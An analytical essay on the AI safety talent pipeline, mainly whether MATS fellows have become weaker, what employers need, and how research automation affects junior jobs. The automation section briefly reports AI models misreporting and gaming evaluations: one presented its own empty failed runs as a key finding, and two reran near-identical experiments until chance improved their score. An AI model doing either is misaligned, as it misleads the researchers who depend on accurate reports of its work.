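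The supply of people with a long interest in AI safety can also recover, because introductory courses keep adding newcomers, and someone who took one in 2023 has now had three years to think about the subject. A long interest is also not the same as talent for research. The argument is a convincing explanation of why fellows might arrive knowing less, but it is no reason to think they will leave as weaker researchers.

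This is the easiest of the critics' arguments to test. An application form could ask when a person first became interested in AI safety, and MATS could compare the answers across cohorts. It could also ask fellows the same questions about the main arguments for and against AI risk when they arrive and when they leave. If few of the people who took an early interest in AI safety are left to recruit, later cohorts should start with lower scores. If newcomers are arriving faster than the field can teach them, later cohorts should also improve less during the program.

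### Who steers the programs

Habryka thought MATS's biggest problem was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher, or even attempted the kind of work the program teaches, which he said made it much harder for them to steer the program. He made similar criticisms of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a community-building organization that for many years had no leader with research experience, and of Open Philanthropy's community-building work, which he thought had suffered from a poor understanding of AI and strategy.

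The staff's judgment matters more as MATS grows. In summer 2022, MATS accepted every mentor who applied. It now rejects most applicants, so the staff have to decide which researchers, and therefore which agendas, get fellows. Kidd said they find this very hard and defer a lot to a committee of experts. He acknowledged that the choice of committee introduces some bias and asked readers to nominate people for it.

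One commenter believed that many of the newer mentors work on easy problems. The commenter did not accept the committee as an excuse, arguing that deferring to a committee makes it easy to avoid responsibility. But they credited Kidd and his colleagues with defending their choices on the merits, and called MATS the most impressively well-run organization they had come across. A program can be well run and still back the wrong research, so the criticism and the praise could both be right.

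Kidd disputed the example of Open Philanthropy. He named several researchers there, including Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, whose work had informed its grants. That shows the funder employed good researchers, but Habryka's complaint was about its community-building.

Neel Nanda, the interpretability mentor, took a position between the two. He generally advises people to get experience in AI safety before founding an organization, because founders constantly make hard judgments, have no mentor to defer to and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. He considered training and recruitment programs a bit less risky to found than research organizations, though their founders still need strong connections and a sense of what will work. Kidd replied that he would take the same chance again on Nanda, who had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. This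 is a good argument for taking chances on new mentors, but a weaker defense of staff who do no research, since Nanda was already a researcher.

Outsiders would struggle to test Habryka's claim by comparing programs, because there are few of them and they differ in many other ways. MATS could run a narrower test by checking whether the streams of the mentors the committee ranked highest produced the most useful research, as judged by people who had not sat on the committee.

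### Following the funder and the companies

The commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* who said that safety nonprofits lack a market's feedback also argued that they rely on prestige and funding instead. In the commenter's view, AI companies largely determine what is prestigious because they employ most of the field's talent, weighted by quality, and only Open Philanthropy, whose outlook is close to Anthropic's, would fund a very large organization. The commenter therefore expected founders who want to grow to end up doing work that AI companies and Open Philanthropy already like. The commenter added that a skeptic could describe MATS as spending scarce safety money to train staff for extremely rich companies.

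Money is less scarce now than that skeptic assumes, but most of it still comes from one source. AI companies also control some of the evidence that could show whether their safety work is any good. According to the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, and communications teams can block research that might alarm the public or help a competitor.

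Habryka thought these pressures also affect the kind of people programs train. The organizations doing the most hiring want people who can carry out assigned work, and a program that serves as their pipeline will be under heavy pressure to supply them. The field also needs people who can run things and decide what to work on, but fewer employers are asking for them.

Kidd agreed that a field can concentrate too much on its most prominent agendas, especially when company staff and nonprofit funders are close. He said MATS deliberately picks some mentors for variety and puts people with divergent views on its selection committee. It also requires people to declare conflicts of interest and deals with those conflicts. He expects the problem to shrink as the program becomes larger and more diverse. That could happen if each expansion brings in mentors the program would otherwise have missed.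 But the same committee and the same main funder will probably influence who those mentors are, so growth alone won't make the program more independent.

Habryka predicted that young people encouraged to start a safety organization would by default end up building reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks that AI models practice on) and selling them to the big AI companies, with only a vague connection to safety. Kidd knew of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote it. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and he offered to bet that many more would appear within one to two years, by November 2027 at the latest. Another commenter thought some of these environments would do good, such as by training models to lie less, so counting the startups would track where founders are going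 without measuring how much harm they do.

Habryka also offered to bet on how well newly founded safety organizations will have turned out after five years, with a small panel of trusted outsiders as judges. Training programs could use a similar panel. It would be slow, but would give them a verdict from people who neither fund them nor hire their graduates.

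## The case for changing the mix before adding more junior researchers

Habryka and the commenters who agree with him think the programs now train weaker people. Other critics are happy with the graduates but argue that the field already gets plenty of junior researchers and lacks people to supervise, manage and fund them. In their view, another hundred graduates of the same kind would mostly increase competition for jobs. Much of the evidence for this view comes from MATS itself.

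### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman held 23 interviews with employers and funders for MATS Research, to update a 2024 report on what technical safety teams need. He typically spoke with team leads, program leads, founders and hiring managers. Their organizations included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and fewer were about policy and governance.

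Interviewees described a shortage of supervision. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so an organization may have the money to hire ten people but the time to supervise only two. It therefore looks for people who can set their own direction and contribute immediately. It also tries hard to avoid weak hires, because they take up supervision that someone else could have used. For this reason, employers trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a researcher they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Fellowships are useful to them because a mentor has watched each fellow work for months.

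Growth could make those references less useful. Employers can interpret a reference only if they know how generous the mentor usually is, and a program that adds mentors to match a growing number of fellows will add many whom employers have never dealt with.

A few larger organizations had staff free to supervise new hires but could not get new posts approved. AI companies also separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. In product work, a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. This work takes years of software experience and outsiders cannot study it, so the companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. Fellows have little chance of getting them, even if the companies grow quickly.

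Some interviewees wanted to assess candidates for longer, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would yield little research but let them screen four to five times as many people. A four-week trial is a third as long as a 12-week fellowship, so the shorter length explains only a threefold gain. To screen more people than that, each supervisor would have to watch more of them at once, and employers are short of supervisors' time.

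Employers also wanted every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from the mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Academic references are little help, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Good evaluations would ease the "lemons" problem, because employers could tell strong graduates from average ones. But the evaluations would stop working if mentors inflated scores to get their fellows hired.

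The remaining proposals concern training. Technical fellows would practice in a large shared codebase, where they would have to understand other people's work and coordinate their changes. Policy fellows would work in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, because much of what they need to know about timing and relationships is not written down. All fellows would get a broader grounding in forecasting, the economics of computing power, and which dangers from AI are plausible.

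None of the six recommendations is to add places, and none would bring in more supervisors soon. They would make junior researchers easier to assess and help them become independent faster, so employers could make better use of the supervision they have.

Teichman calls the study a synthesis of impressions. He does not report how many interviewees made each point, or how many people they wanted to hire. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, so employers it rarely deals with may be missing. Employers also have an incentive to ask for better-prepared graduates when somebody else pays for the preparation. The main finding, a shortage of supervision, is still fairly credible because it counts against MATS's own decision to add cohorts. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman said he had not formally checked but thought its broad categories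 were still sound.

### Which roles are hard to fill

Technical employers still mostly want Iterators, who run experiments within an existing agenda. But most of the technical organizations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. In the past, he said, most organizations needed one Connector to found them and Iterators for everything else. AI companies now want a mixture of the two, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste. Demand is also growing for Amplifiers, who manage and support research, especially in policy.

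Someone applying now who joins MATS in June 2027 and takes an extension will look for work in 2028, after the two years are up. If the employers are right, a program that selects Iterators to meet today's demand is training people for jobs that will have changed. The share of Connectors among MATS fellows appears to have fallen, which suggests that the program may be moving away from what employers expect to need.

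Żurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, describes the shortages role by role. Research managers are especially hard to find, although people can do the job well without being great researchers. Security experts are also in demand. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for security skills, but very few programs teach them. In policy, employers want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and political knowledge, though this is the area Żurek is least sure about.

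Organizations can usually hire operations staff such as accountants and lawyers from outside AI safety, but someone who runs a research program has to know the field. For senior posts such as head of operations, employers mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who do not share the mission. An empty post at that level can prevent an organization from hiring several researchers, because nobody is available to run the recruitment or manage a bigger team.

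Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving had 11 staff in March 2026 and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. That is about $14 million per staff member. When Coefficient Giving tried to hire more AI grantmakers in spring 2026, it extended the deadline because too few people applied.

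The evidence for a shortage of founders and leaders is much weaker. Żurek suspects there is one, but found only anecdotes.

Some of these shortages are of experienced people, and others are of people trained for a particular job. A program can help with the second kind fairly quickly. Coefficient Giving has hired grantmakers straight out of university, including one who said it was his first real full-time job. A three-month program cannot give a graduate years of experience managing research. Advocates of a different mix often call for more "senior" people and more "generalists" together, but new junior programs would mainly help with the shortage of generalists.

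Kairos and Constellation argue that AI safety needs generalists who can run programs, manage staff, recruit or start organizations. In April 2026 they announced the Generator Residency, a three-month program for 15 to 30 people to plan and run their own projects, such as a conference or a recruiting service. They hoped to find jobs within a year for most of the residents who wanted them. Kairos based its argument on two years of running programs and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, but it was also advertising a program to meet the need it described.

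Kairos counted about seven fellowships for roles outside research, with around 300 fellows in 2026, compared with 2,000 or more fellows in research. Kairos also estimated that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, so the two kinds of training are about the same size in proportion to their existing workforces.

The numbers of qualified applicants are better evidence. Kairos said that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract between none and five, even when hundreds of people apply. One more qualified applicant helps an employer who has two far more than one who has thirty. Suppose applicants are drawn at random from the pool of qualified people and the employer can always identify the best one. The best of *n* applicants is then, on average, *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way up the pool. With thirty applicants,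 that is the 97th percentile, and ten more raise it only to the 98th. With two applicants, it is the 67th percentile, and one more raises it to the 75th. The extra research applicants would matter more if a few researchers are vastly better than the rest, as Kairos believes.

Commenters on Żurek's review doubted that generalists are so rare. Żurek had written that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community. One commenter replied that the environmental, labor and civil rights movements employ tens of thousands of organizers, and suggested that AI safety employers were looking in the wrong places. Żurek answered that such people exist but that employers have no obvious place to find them. If that is the main obstacle, a recruiter who knows those movements might help more than another training program, although an experienced organizer would still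 have to learn the field.

### Whether the field can absorb its graduates

Nobody seems to publish a count of AI safety openings. Żurek found no reliable headcount for 2026, and the best estimate she knew of dated from 2023. Any comparison of jobs with graduates therefore depends heavily on Kidd's estimates of the field's size and growth, which imply 500 to 1,000 new jobs a year. If a tenth of the field's 2,000 to 4,000 workers leave each year, employers have another 200 to 400 places to fill, for a total of 700 to 1,400. More than 2,000 people complete research fellowships each year, and some of the openings are not in research or require experience that fellows lack.

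The numbers balance only if between 30 and 72 percent of completions belong to people who return to a degree or enter another program. No one has published the share of fellows who take a second fellowship, so it is impossible to tell how many graduates are left without a job.

Even a high share would be ambiguous. Someone who goes from SPAR to MATS is following the usual order and will probably be easier to hire afterwards, but someone who finishes MATS and then starts another full-time fellowship may be waiting for a job that does not exist. Programs could tell these cases apart by asking applicants which fellowships they have completed and how many jobs they have applied for since.

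More funding could create many more jobs. Coefficient Giving's commitments are on course to rise by about $650 million in 2026, or $490 million without the grant to Resolution. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, $490 million would pay for about 1,600 people for a year. Much of the money will go to computing power or be spread over several years, but even half would employ about 800 people, roughly as many as the field now adds in a year. Employers would still need people to supervise the new hires.

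Żurek says that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, although many also accept less than 3 percent of applicants. Either most applicants fall short or the programs fail to recognize good ones. She suspects that programs miss a lot of good people, since even the best selection methods are only moderately good at predicting job performance and reviewers have little time for each application. Either way, funding more places would do little until selection or the supply of strong applicants improved.

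One objection is that senior researchers were once junior, so a field that stops training beginners now will have fewer supervisors later. Some people also advance quickly. Marius Hobbhahn started doing safety research on the side in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which he still runs. But he is an exceptional case, whom Bergal chose for her testimonials, and he was already partway through a doctorate when he joined MATS.

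A simple model shows when training more beginners produces more supervisors. Suppose each supervisor takes on three juniors at a time, and one of the three is ready to supervise others after three years. The number of supervisors then doubles every three years, which is growth of 26 percent a year and happens to be close to Kidd's estimate for working researchers. If research managers saved each supervisor enough time to take on 4.5 juniors, growth would rise to 36 percent. A larger pool of applicants for those junior places raises growth only if it lets employers choose juniors who are more likely to become supervisors.

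Growth in fellowships could still help in this model, because a fellowship is supervised training. But most of MATS's mentors are senior people whom employers also need as managers, so the time they spend on fellows may leave less for new employees. A program adds to the total supervision available when it brings in mentors who would not otherwise have supervised anyone, or when its research managers do part of the supervising.

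### What automation does to junior jobs

Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Some teams at AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had completely changed in three years. They were moving toward AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and could build whole software features. Experienced engineers got much more out of these agents because they noticed badly designed code and corrected the agent. Juniors often accepted the agent's code, and somebody had to rewrite it later.

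One commenter on Bergal's post expected AI to overtake top human experts around 2028 and guessed that half of the next year's newcomers would never catch up with AI at research. The commenter would already put less effort into recruiting complete beginners. But Bergal argues that many people become useful within a year, and another commenter replied that able newcomers use AI to learn faster and do not need five years of research experience to contribute.

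That commenter also thought that research accounts for very little of people's impact in AI safety. They thought most of it comes from helping others understand AI and what is at stake, and some from building tools that help countries or companies cooperate. The first commenter agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications, but argued that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, because those people would gain nothing from working with them.

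By late 2026, AI could do a substantial part of a junior researcher's work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often OpenAI's agents finish such tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the software that serves models to users.

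OpenAI found that its median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The question favors the new model because an engineer hired today would have it too. The poll shows how much the tools have improved in two years, but not whether a researcher would rather work alone with the new model or share it with a junior colleague.

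The cost of these tools is a problem for fellowships. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate, the largest monthly compute budget at MATS would last less than seven days. Employers increasingly want people who can direct many agents at once, and most fellows cannot afford to practice at that scale.

Models are much weaker at the parts of research that require judgment. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI had given six models 11 tasks from its own work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standard Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.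 When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

Newer models have closed part of the gap. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent in November. No model met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

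Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI models could carry out a whole research project. They gave each of two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new training method, then compared the results with a recent method that people had invented and neither model had seen. The better result achieved 15 percent of that method's gains once the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, so people had to check everything the models reported. Owen and Bye expect the gap to shrink because recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

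*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar divide in two case studies, in which agents make progress when success is easy to check but cannot yet handle an open-ended research question.

The skills that models lack are largely those employers call research taste, and most juniors lack them too. A junior who mainly runs experiments someone else designed now competes with models that improve every few months. Checking the models' work takes the same judgment as planning the experiment, so it is hard to hand to a beginner. Agents also take up supervisors' time, since an experienced researcher can spend a free afternoon on either one fellow or several agents. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

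Better agents have not yet reduced the demand for people in safety work, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI reported that the time its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other teams. Growth sped up after a security incident in July, so part of the rise was a response to that incident. The transfers fit the argument for a different mix, since they moved existing researchers into safety work.

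OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A fellow who finishes the MATS program in August 2027 would have about seven months before that date. If OpenAI meets its goal, even someone who becomes useful within a year could arrive too late for ordinary research work. Kairos trains generalists partly because it considers it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other work. Epoch's results give that idea only limited support, because the models also fell short at graphic design and other work that depends on judgment.

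A junior researcher can become a supervisor in a few years, so an organization that expects to need human supervisors in 2030 has good reason to keep hiring juniors, even if an AI agent would be more helpful this year. An organization that expects AI to do most research by 2028 has much less reason to start training new researchers now.

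## Whether the fellows have become weaker

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd wrote in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka replied that something terrible must be going on in the way MATS evaluates people. He thought the median fellow had very obviously become weaker over the last few cohorts, and he had assumed that MATS knew this and accepted it in order to grow.

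Kidd had no charts ready, but he said that mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen consistently. Habryka accepted that recent fellows might be better at machine learning, but still considered them obviously worse contributors to the field than those in the early cohorts. Both could be right, because MATS could ask more of its applicants every year and still end up with fellows who contribute less if it asked for the wrong things.

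Kidd also compared MATS with SPAR, which had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, and said he would bet that the average SPAR participant had significantly less research impact than the average MATS participant. Habryka agreed. His claim was that the people MATS selected had been getting weaker, not that its selection was worse than useless.

### What people saw for themselves

The former fellow who attended both cohort 4.0, in summer 2023, and cohort 8.0, in summer 2025, guessed that quality had gone down slightly. They met some excellent people in 8.0, but fewer who impressed them as much as a few people in 4.0 had. But they also remembered more very incompetent people in 4.0.

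If that memory is accurate, the best and the weakest fellows both became rarer. Another commenter suggested this was because MATS used to select people for their interest in a niche subject and now selects them for coding skill. The commenter thought the early fellows may have been a bit worse on average but more varied, so the early cohorts produced more exceptional people and had more impact overall. The commenter called this mostly armchair reasoning.

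Some invented numbers show how fellows could improve on average while the number of exceptional researchers falls. Suppose ability is normally distributed, and an early cohort has 60 fellows who average 0 on some scale, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.3. A later cohort is larger and better on average, with 100 fellows who average 0.2, but its standard deviation is only 1. If an exceptional researcher is someone above 2.5, the early cohort should contain about 1.6 of them and the later one about 1.1. In its retrospective on summer 2023, MATS attributed most of its expected impact to its most promising fellows.

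Habryka's most specific complaint was that half the fellows could not really explain, at the end of the program, why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd said that his own experience contradicted this. The former fellow called the complaint "sadly somewhat true," having met people in 8.0 who seemed never to have thought about the question. The former fellow still believed that most of the cohort was very concerned about the threat but, when asked how large that majority was, put it nearer 55 percent than 80. In a poll they ran during the program, a significant minority said they had preordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the danger from AI.

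These two estimates look similar but measure different things, because how well someone explains an argument may not reflect how much it worries them. The former fellow also said that few people in either cohort were strongly convinced of the danger, which suggests that less changed between 2023 and 2025 than Habryka thinks.

MATS seems to have taught less of this material over time. Fellows in cohort 4.0 had to take an online course on AI safety at the start, while those in 8.0 did not. But the course may not have made much difference. According to MATS, about a quarter of the 2023 fellows attended none of its discussion groups and only about 15 percent attended all four, partly because some mentors told them to give the course low priority.

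Since then, MATS has started to test applicants for some understanding of the danger. Applicants for summer 2026 had to rank a list of AI risks, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1 percent of applicants in the top fifth of scores ended up on at least one mentor's list of people to accept, compared with 3.8 percent in the bottom fifth. Most low scorers dropped out before mentors saw their applications. So MATS does consider the subject when it selects people, but an applicant can score well by learning which risks the field takes most seriously without understanding why.

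### Acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, 15 percent in summer 2023 (69 out of 461) and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 126 offers for 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 percent.

The last two figures may not be comparable. The 4.3 percent for 2025 is based on everyone who submitted the first stage, and Kidd said the rate was about 7 percent among those who completed every stage. MATS became less selective in 2026 if the comparison is with the 4.3 percent, but more selective if it is with the 7 percent.

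Selectivity did not increase with every earlier cohort, either. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for cohort 6.0 in summer 2024 and 878 for cohort 7.0 the following winter. Both cohorts had about 80 to 90 fellows, so the acceptance rate rose from roughly 7 percent to between 9 and 10 percent. Applications then rose to 1,454, fell to 1,296 and rose again to 2,210.

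Some of the growth in applications comes from people reapplying. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 applicants for summer 2026, about a quarter of the total, had applied before. Someone who applies three times and gets in once adds three applications but only one fellow. Now that MATS runs three cohorts a year, people can reapply more often, which could lower the acceptance rate even if no new people become interested.

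### How much a lower acceptance rate is worth

Even an accurate acceptance rate is a poor guide to how good the fellows are. Suppose applicants' ability is normally distributed and the program admits those who score highest on a test. Scores have a correlation of 0.5 with ability, so they account for a quarter of the variation in it. The average ability of the people admitted is then half their average test score, with both measured in standard deviations above the average applicant.

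If the program admits 10 percent of applicants, the fellows' test scores average 1.75 standard deviations above the pool, so their ability averages 0.88 above it. If it admits 5 percent, the averages rise to 2.06 and 1.03. Halving the admission rate therefore raises the average fellow's ability by only 0.15 standard deviations.

A change in the applicant pool can easily cancel that. The table starts with 1,200 applicants for 120 places, then shows three ways the number of applicants could double. Ability is measured relative to the average of the original 1,200.

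| Case | Acceptance rate | Average ability of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 applicants | 10% | 0.88 |
| 1,200 more who are just as able | 5% | 1.03 |
| 1,200 more who average one standard deviation lower | 5% | 0.74 |
| 1,200 more who are just as able, but the test's correlation with ability falls to 0.4 | 5% | 0.83 |

In the third case, the weaker newcomers take about a quarter of the places. Many got in through luck on the test, so their ability averages only 0.16. The cohort would get worse if the newcomers averaged more than about 0.4 standard deviations below the original applicants. The last case corresponds to Habryka's argument that applicants learn to look suitable. If the test's correlation with ability fell below about 0.43, the program would lose all it had gained from having twice as many applicants.

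The same model supports Kidd's argument more strongly over the long run when applied to the actual rates. A drop from 33 percent to 4.3 percent would raise the average fellow from 0.55 to 1.06, so the average applicant would have to be about half a standard deviation weaker to cancel the improvement. That could have happened, since the first applicants included many people with a long interest in the subject, but it is much less clear that it did. Using 5.7 percent for 2025 instead of 4.3 percent would lower the average fellow by only 0.06, so the choice between the two figures hardly matters.

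Little is known about how able the applicants are, but until recently they were becoming better qualified on paper. In MATS's figures, the share of applicants with a doctorate rose from 20 percent for cohort 6.0 to 28 percent for 9.0, and the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44 to 35 percent. The accompanying summary wrongly describes the opposite trend. The share with a doctorate drops to 8 percent for summer 2026, but that year's categories add up to only 75 percent, so a quarter of the applicants are missing. The drop is more likely to reflect a change in how MATS recorded education than a sudden loss of applicants with doctorates. Degrees are also an imperfect guide to ability in safety research, especially for the people Habryka has in mind, who made up for a lack of credentials with years of thinking about the problem.

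### What mentors thought of their fellows

The best available data on fellows after admission come from the unsigned 31-part analysis of MATS selection data, dated May 10, 2026, which was meant to help design the selection process for autumn 2026. Several of its written summaries do not match its tables, so the tables are the better source.

MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares four cohorts. Mentors score each fellow on skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. The mentor evaluation is the average of these four scores, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10.

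| Cohort | Fellows evaluated | Mean | Median | Share scoring 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 95 | 7.20 | 7.25 | 22% |
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 76 | 7.34 | 7.38 | 33% |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 106 | 7.16 | 7.25 | 25% |
| 9.0 (winter 2026) | 93 | 7.52 | 7.50 | 40% |

These scores fit neither man's account. Habryka said that the median had gone down continuously, but here it went up, down and up again, and the latest is the highest. Kidd said that mentor ratings had consistently increased, but when he wrote that, the latest complete cohort, 8.0, had the lowest mean of the three cohorts in the table up to then.

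According to the summary, the share of fellows scoring 8 or more stays around 25 to 35 percent, but it actually ranges from 22 to 40 percent. The 22 percent figure, for cohort 6.0, is doubtful. The same source gives that cohort's upper quartile as 8.12, so about a quarter of its fellows scored at least that much. The true share must therefore be at least 25 percent, and the improvement since 6.0 is a little smaller than it looks.

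Some of the movement is probably chance. Given the spread of scores, two equally good cohorts of this size could easily differ by 0.3. The rise of 0.32 from 6.0 to 9.0 is about at that limit, and the rise of 0.36 from 8.0 to 9.0 is slightly more than chance would usually produce. MATS added a partly centralized review of applications for 9.0, but the analysis does not credit it with an improvement and describes the scores as remarkably stable. It suggests that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does, and notes that keeping the same scores while admitting more people is an achievement in itself.

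The spread of scores only weakly supports the idea that early cohorts were more varied. The middle half of fellows' scores spanned about 1.7 points in cohort 6.0, 1.5 in 7.0 and 1.2 in 8.0, but rose back to 1.5 in 9.0. Scores that stop at 10 are also a poor way to identify exceptional people, because a very good fellow and the best researcher of the decade can both get a 10.

A bigger limitation is that the scores start only in summer 2024, while Habryka was comparing recent fellows with those of the early cohorts. The series cannot go back further because mentors answered different questions before then. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, for example, reports that mentors thought 77 percent of the fellows they evaluated could get a paper into a top conference, 41 percent could get a job offer from an AI safety team and 16 percent could found an organization within a year.

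The series also ends before the fastest growth. Cohorts grew only modestly between 6.0 and 9.0, and the analysis predates any mentor evaluations of the 120 fellows in the summer 2026 cohort. The scores are decent evidence that MATS did not get noticeably worse, in its mentors' judgment, over two years of moderate growth, but they can't show what happens when the yearly intake doubles or triples.

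### How well applications predict the scores

Kidd also cited rising scores on the coding test, a standard industry assessment from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* shows why these scores are weak evidence. The test was fairly good at predicting who got in. In cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, there was a 70 to 78 percent chance that a random applicant who passed MATS's bar had a higher coding score than a random applicant who did not. With a useless test, the chance would be 50 percent.

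At MATS, fellows' coding scores barely predicted how mentors would rate them once the program began. The correlation was −0.11 in cohort 7.0, −0.18 in 8.0 and 0.02 in 9.0. In cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, better coders also tended to score lower on knowledge of AI safety and on commitment to its aims. In 8.0, coding scores had a correlation of −0.33 with each.

A mentor who accepts someone with a poor coding score usually has another reason to want them, such as unusual knowledge of AI safety. Among fellows, the weaker coders will therefore tend to know more about the subject, even if coding and knowledge are unrelated among applicants as a whole. This pattern does not prove that coding is unimportant or that good coders care less about AI risk.

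Any admission test also looks less useful when studied only among the people it admitted, because they all did well on it. In the earlier example, the test has a correlation of 0.5 with ability among all applicants. If the program admits the top 5 percent, the correlation among those admitted is only 0.21, and the test explains about 4 percent of the variation in their ability instead of 25 percent. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found that the overall application score did not predict how 87 applicants performed on a separate take-home test, and it includes the same caution.

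MATS did not admit people on coding scores alone, so the fellows' scores still varied a good deal. If higher scores had a strong positive effect on fellows' work, it should have shown up in at least one of three cohorts. A cohort with better coding scores is therefore not necessarily better. The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS had already replaced the CodeSignal assessment with its own version in 2026.

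MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding score with education, experience and, from 8.0 onward, reviewers' scores for things like research independence and publication record. Together, these explained 8 percent of the variation in mentor evaluations in cohort 7.0, 34 percent in 8.0 and 26 percent in 9.0. Its summary says the figure was below 25 percent in every cohort, but that is true only of 7.0.

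The 34 percent figure is probably too high. It comes from 67 fellows and about nine predictors, and with so few people some predictors will fit by chance. Nine random predictors would explain about 14 percent of the variation on average. For cohort 7.0, which had about five predictors and 57 fellows, random predictors would explain 9 percent, slightly more than the real applications did.

MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* confirms the suspicion with a larger sample, 86 fellows from cohort 8.0, and somewhat different information from their applications. The reviewers' four scores explained 16 percent of the variation in mentor evaluations, and adding counts of each applicant's skills and experience raised this to 20 percent. For 9.0, the figures were 18 and 21 percent. Applications seem to explain about a quarter of the variation at most, and probably less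 after accounting for chance.

The reviewers' four scores predicted mentor evaluations about equally well in 8.0 and 9.0, whereas Habryka's argument implies that admission scores are losing their predictive value. This is only slight evidence against him, because it compares just two cohorts half a year apart.

When selection is this uncertain, a program can reliably turn away the weakest applicants, but ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork, according to the analysis. That weakens Kidd's claim that MATS can keep its standard high simply by being strict. It also means MATS must be rejecting many people who would have done as well as those it accepted, so it might be able to add places without lowering the fellows' average quality very much.

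### Publications

Publications depend less on one mentor's opinion, but they take time. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists how many former fellows had at least one publication by spring 2026. It gives most cohorts in two rows, and adding these together produces the following rates:

| Cohort | Former fellows in the data | With at least one publication | Rate |
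|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 51 | 33 | 65% |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 87 | 12 | 14% |

The sharp drop at the end can't be used to judge quality, because the most recent fellows had had little time to publish. Cohort 9 had finished its main program only about six weeks before the analysis, so many of its papers would still have been drafts, and cohort 8 had had less than a year. The earlier cohorts are more informative, because fellows from cohorts 6 and 7 had published more often than those from cohort 5 despite having had less time. That is some evidence against a decline between early 2024 and early 2025, although the differences are small enough to be partly chance.

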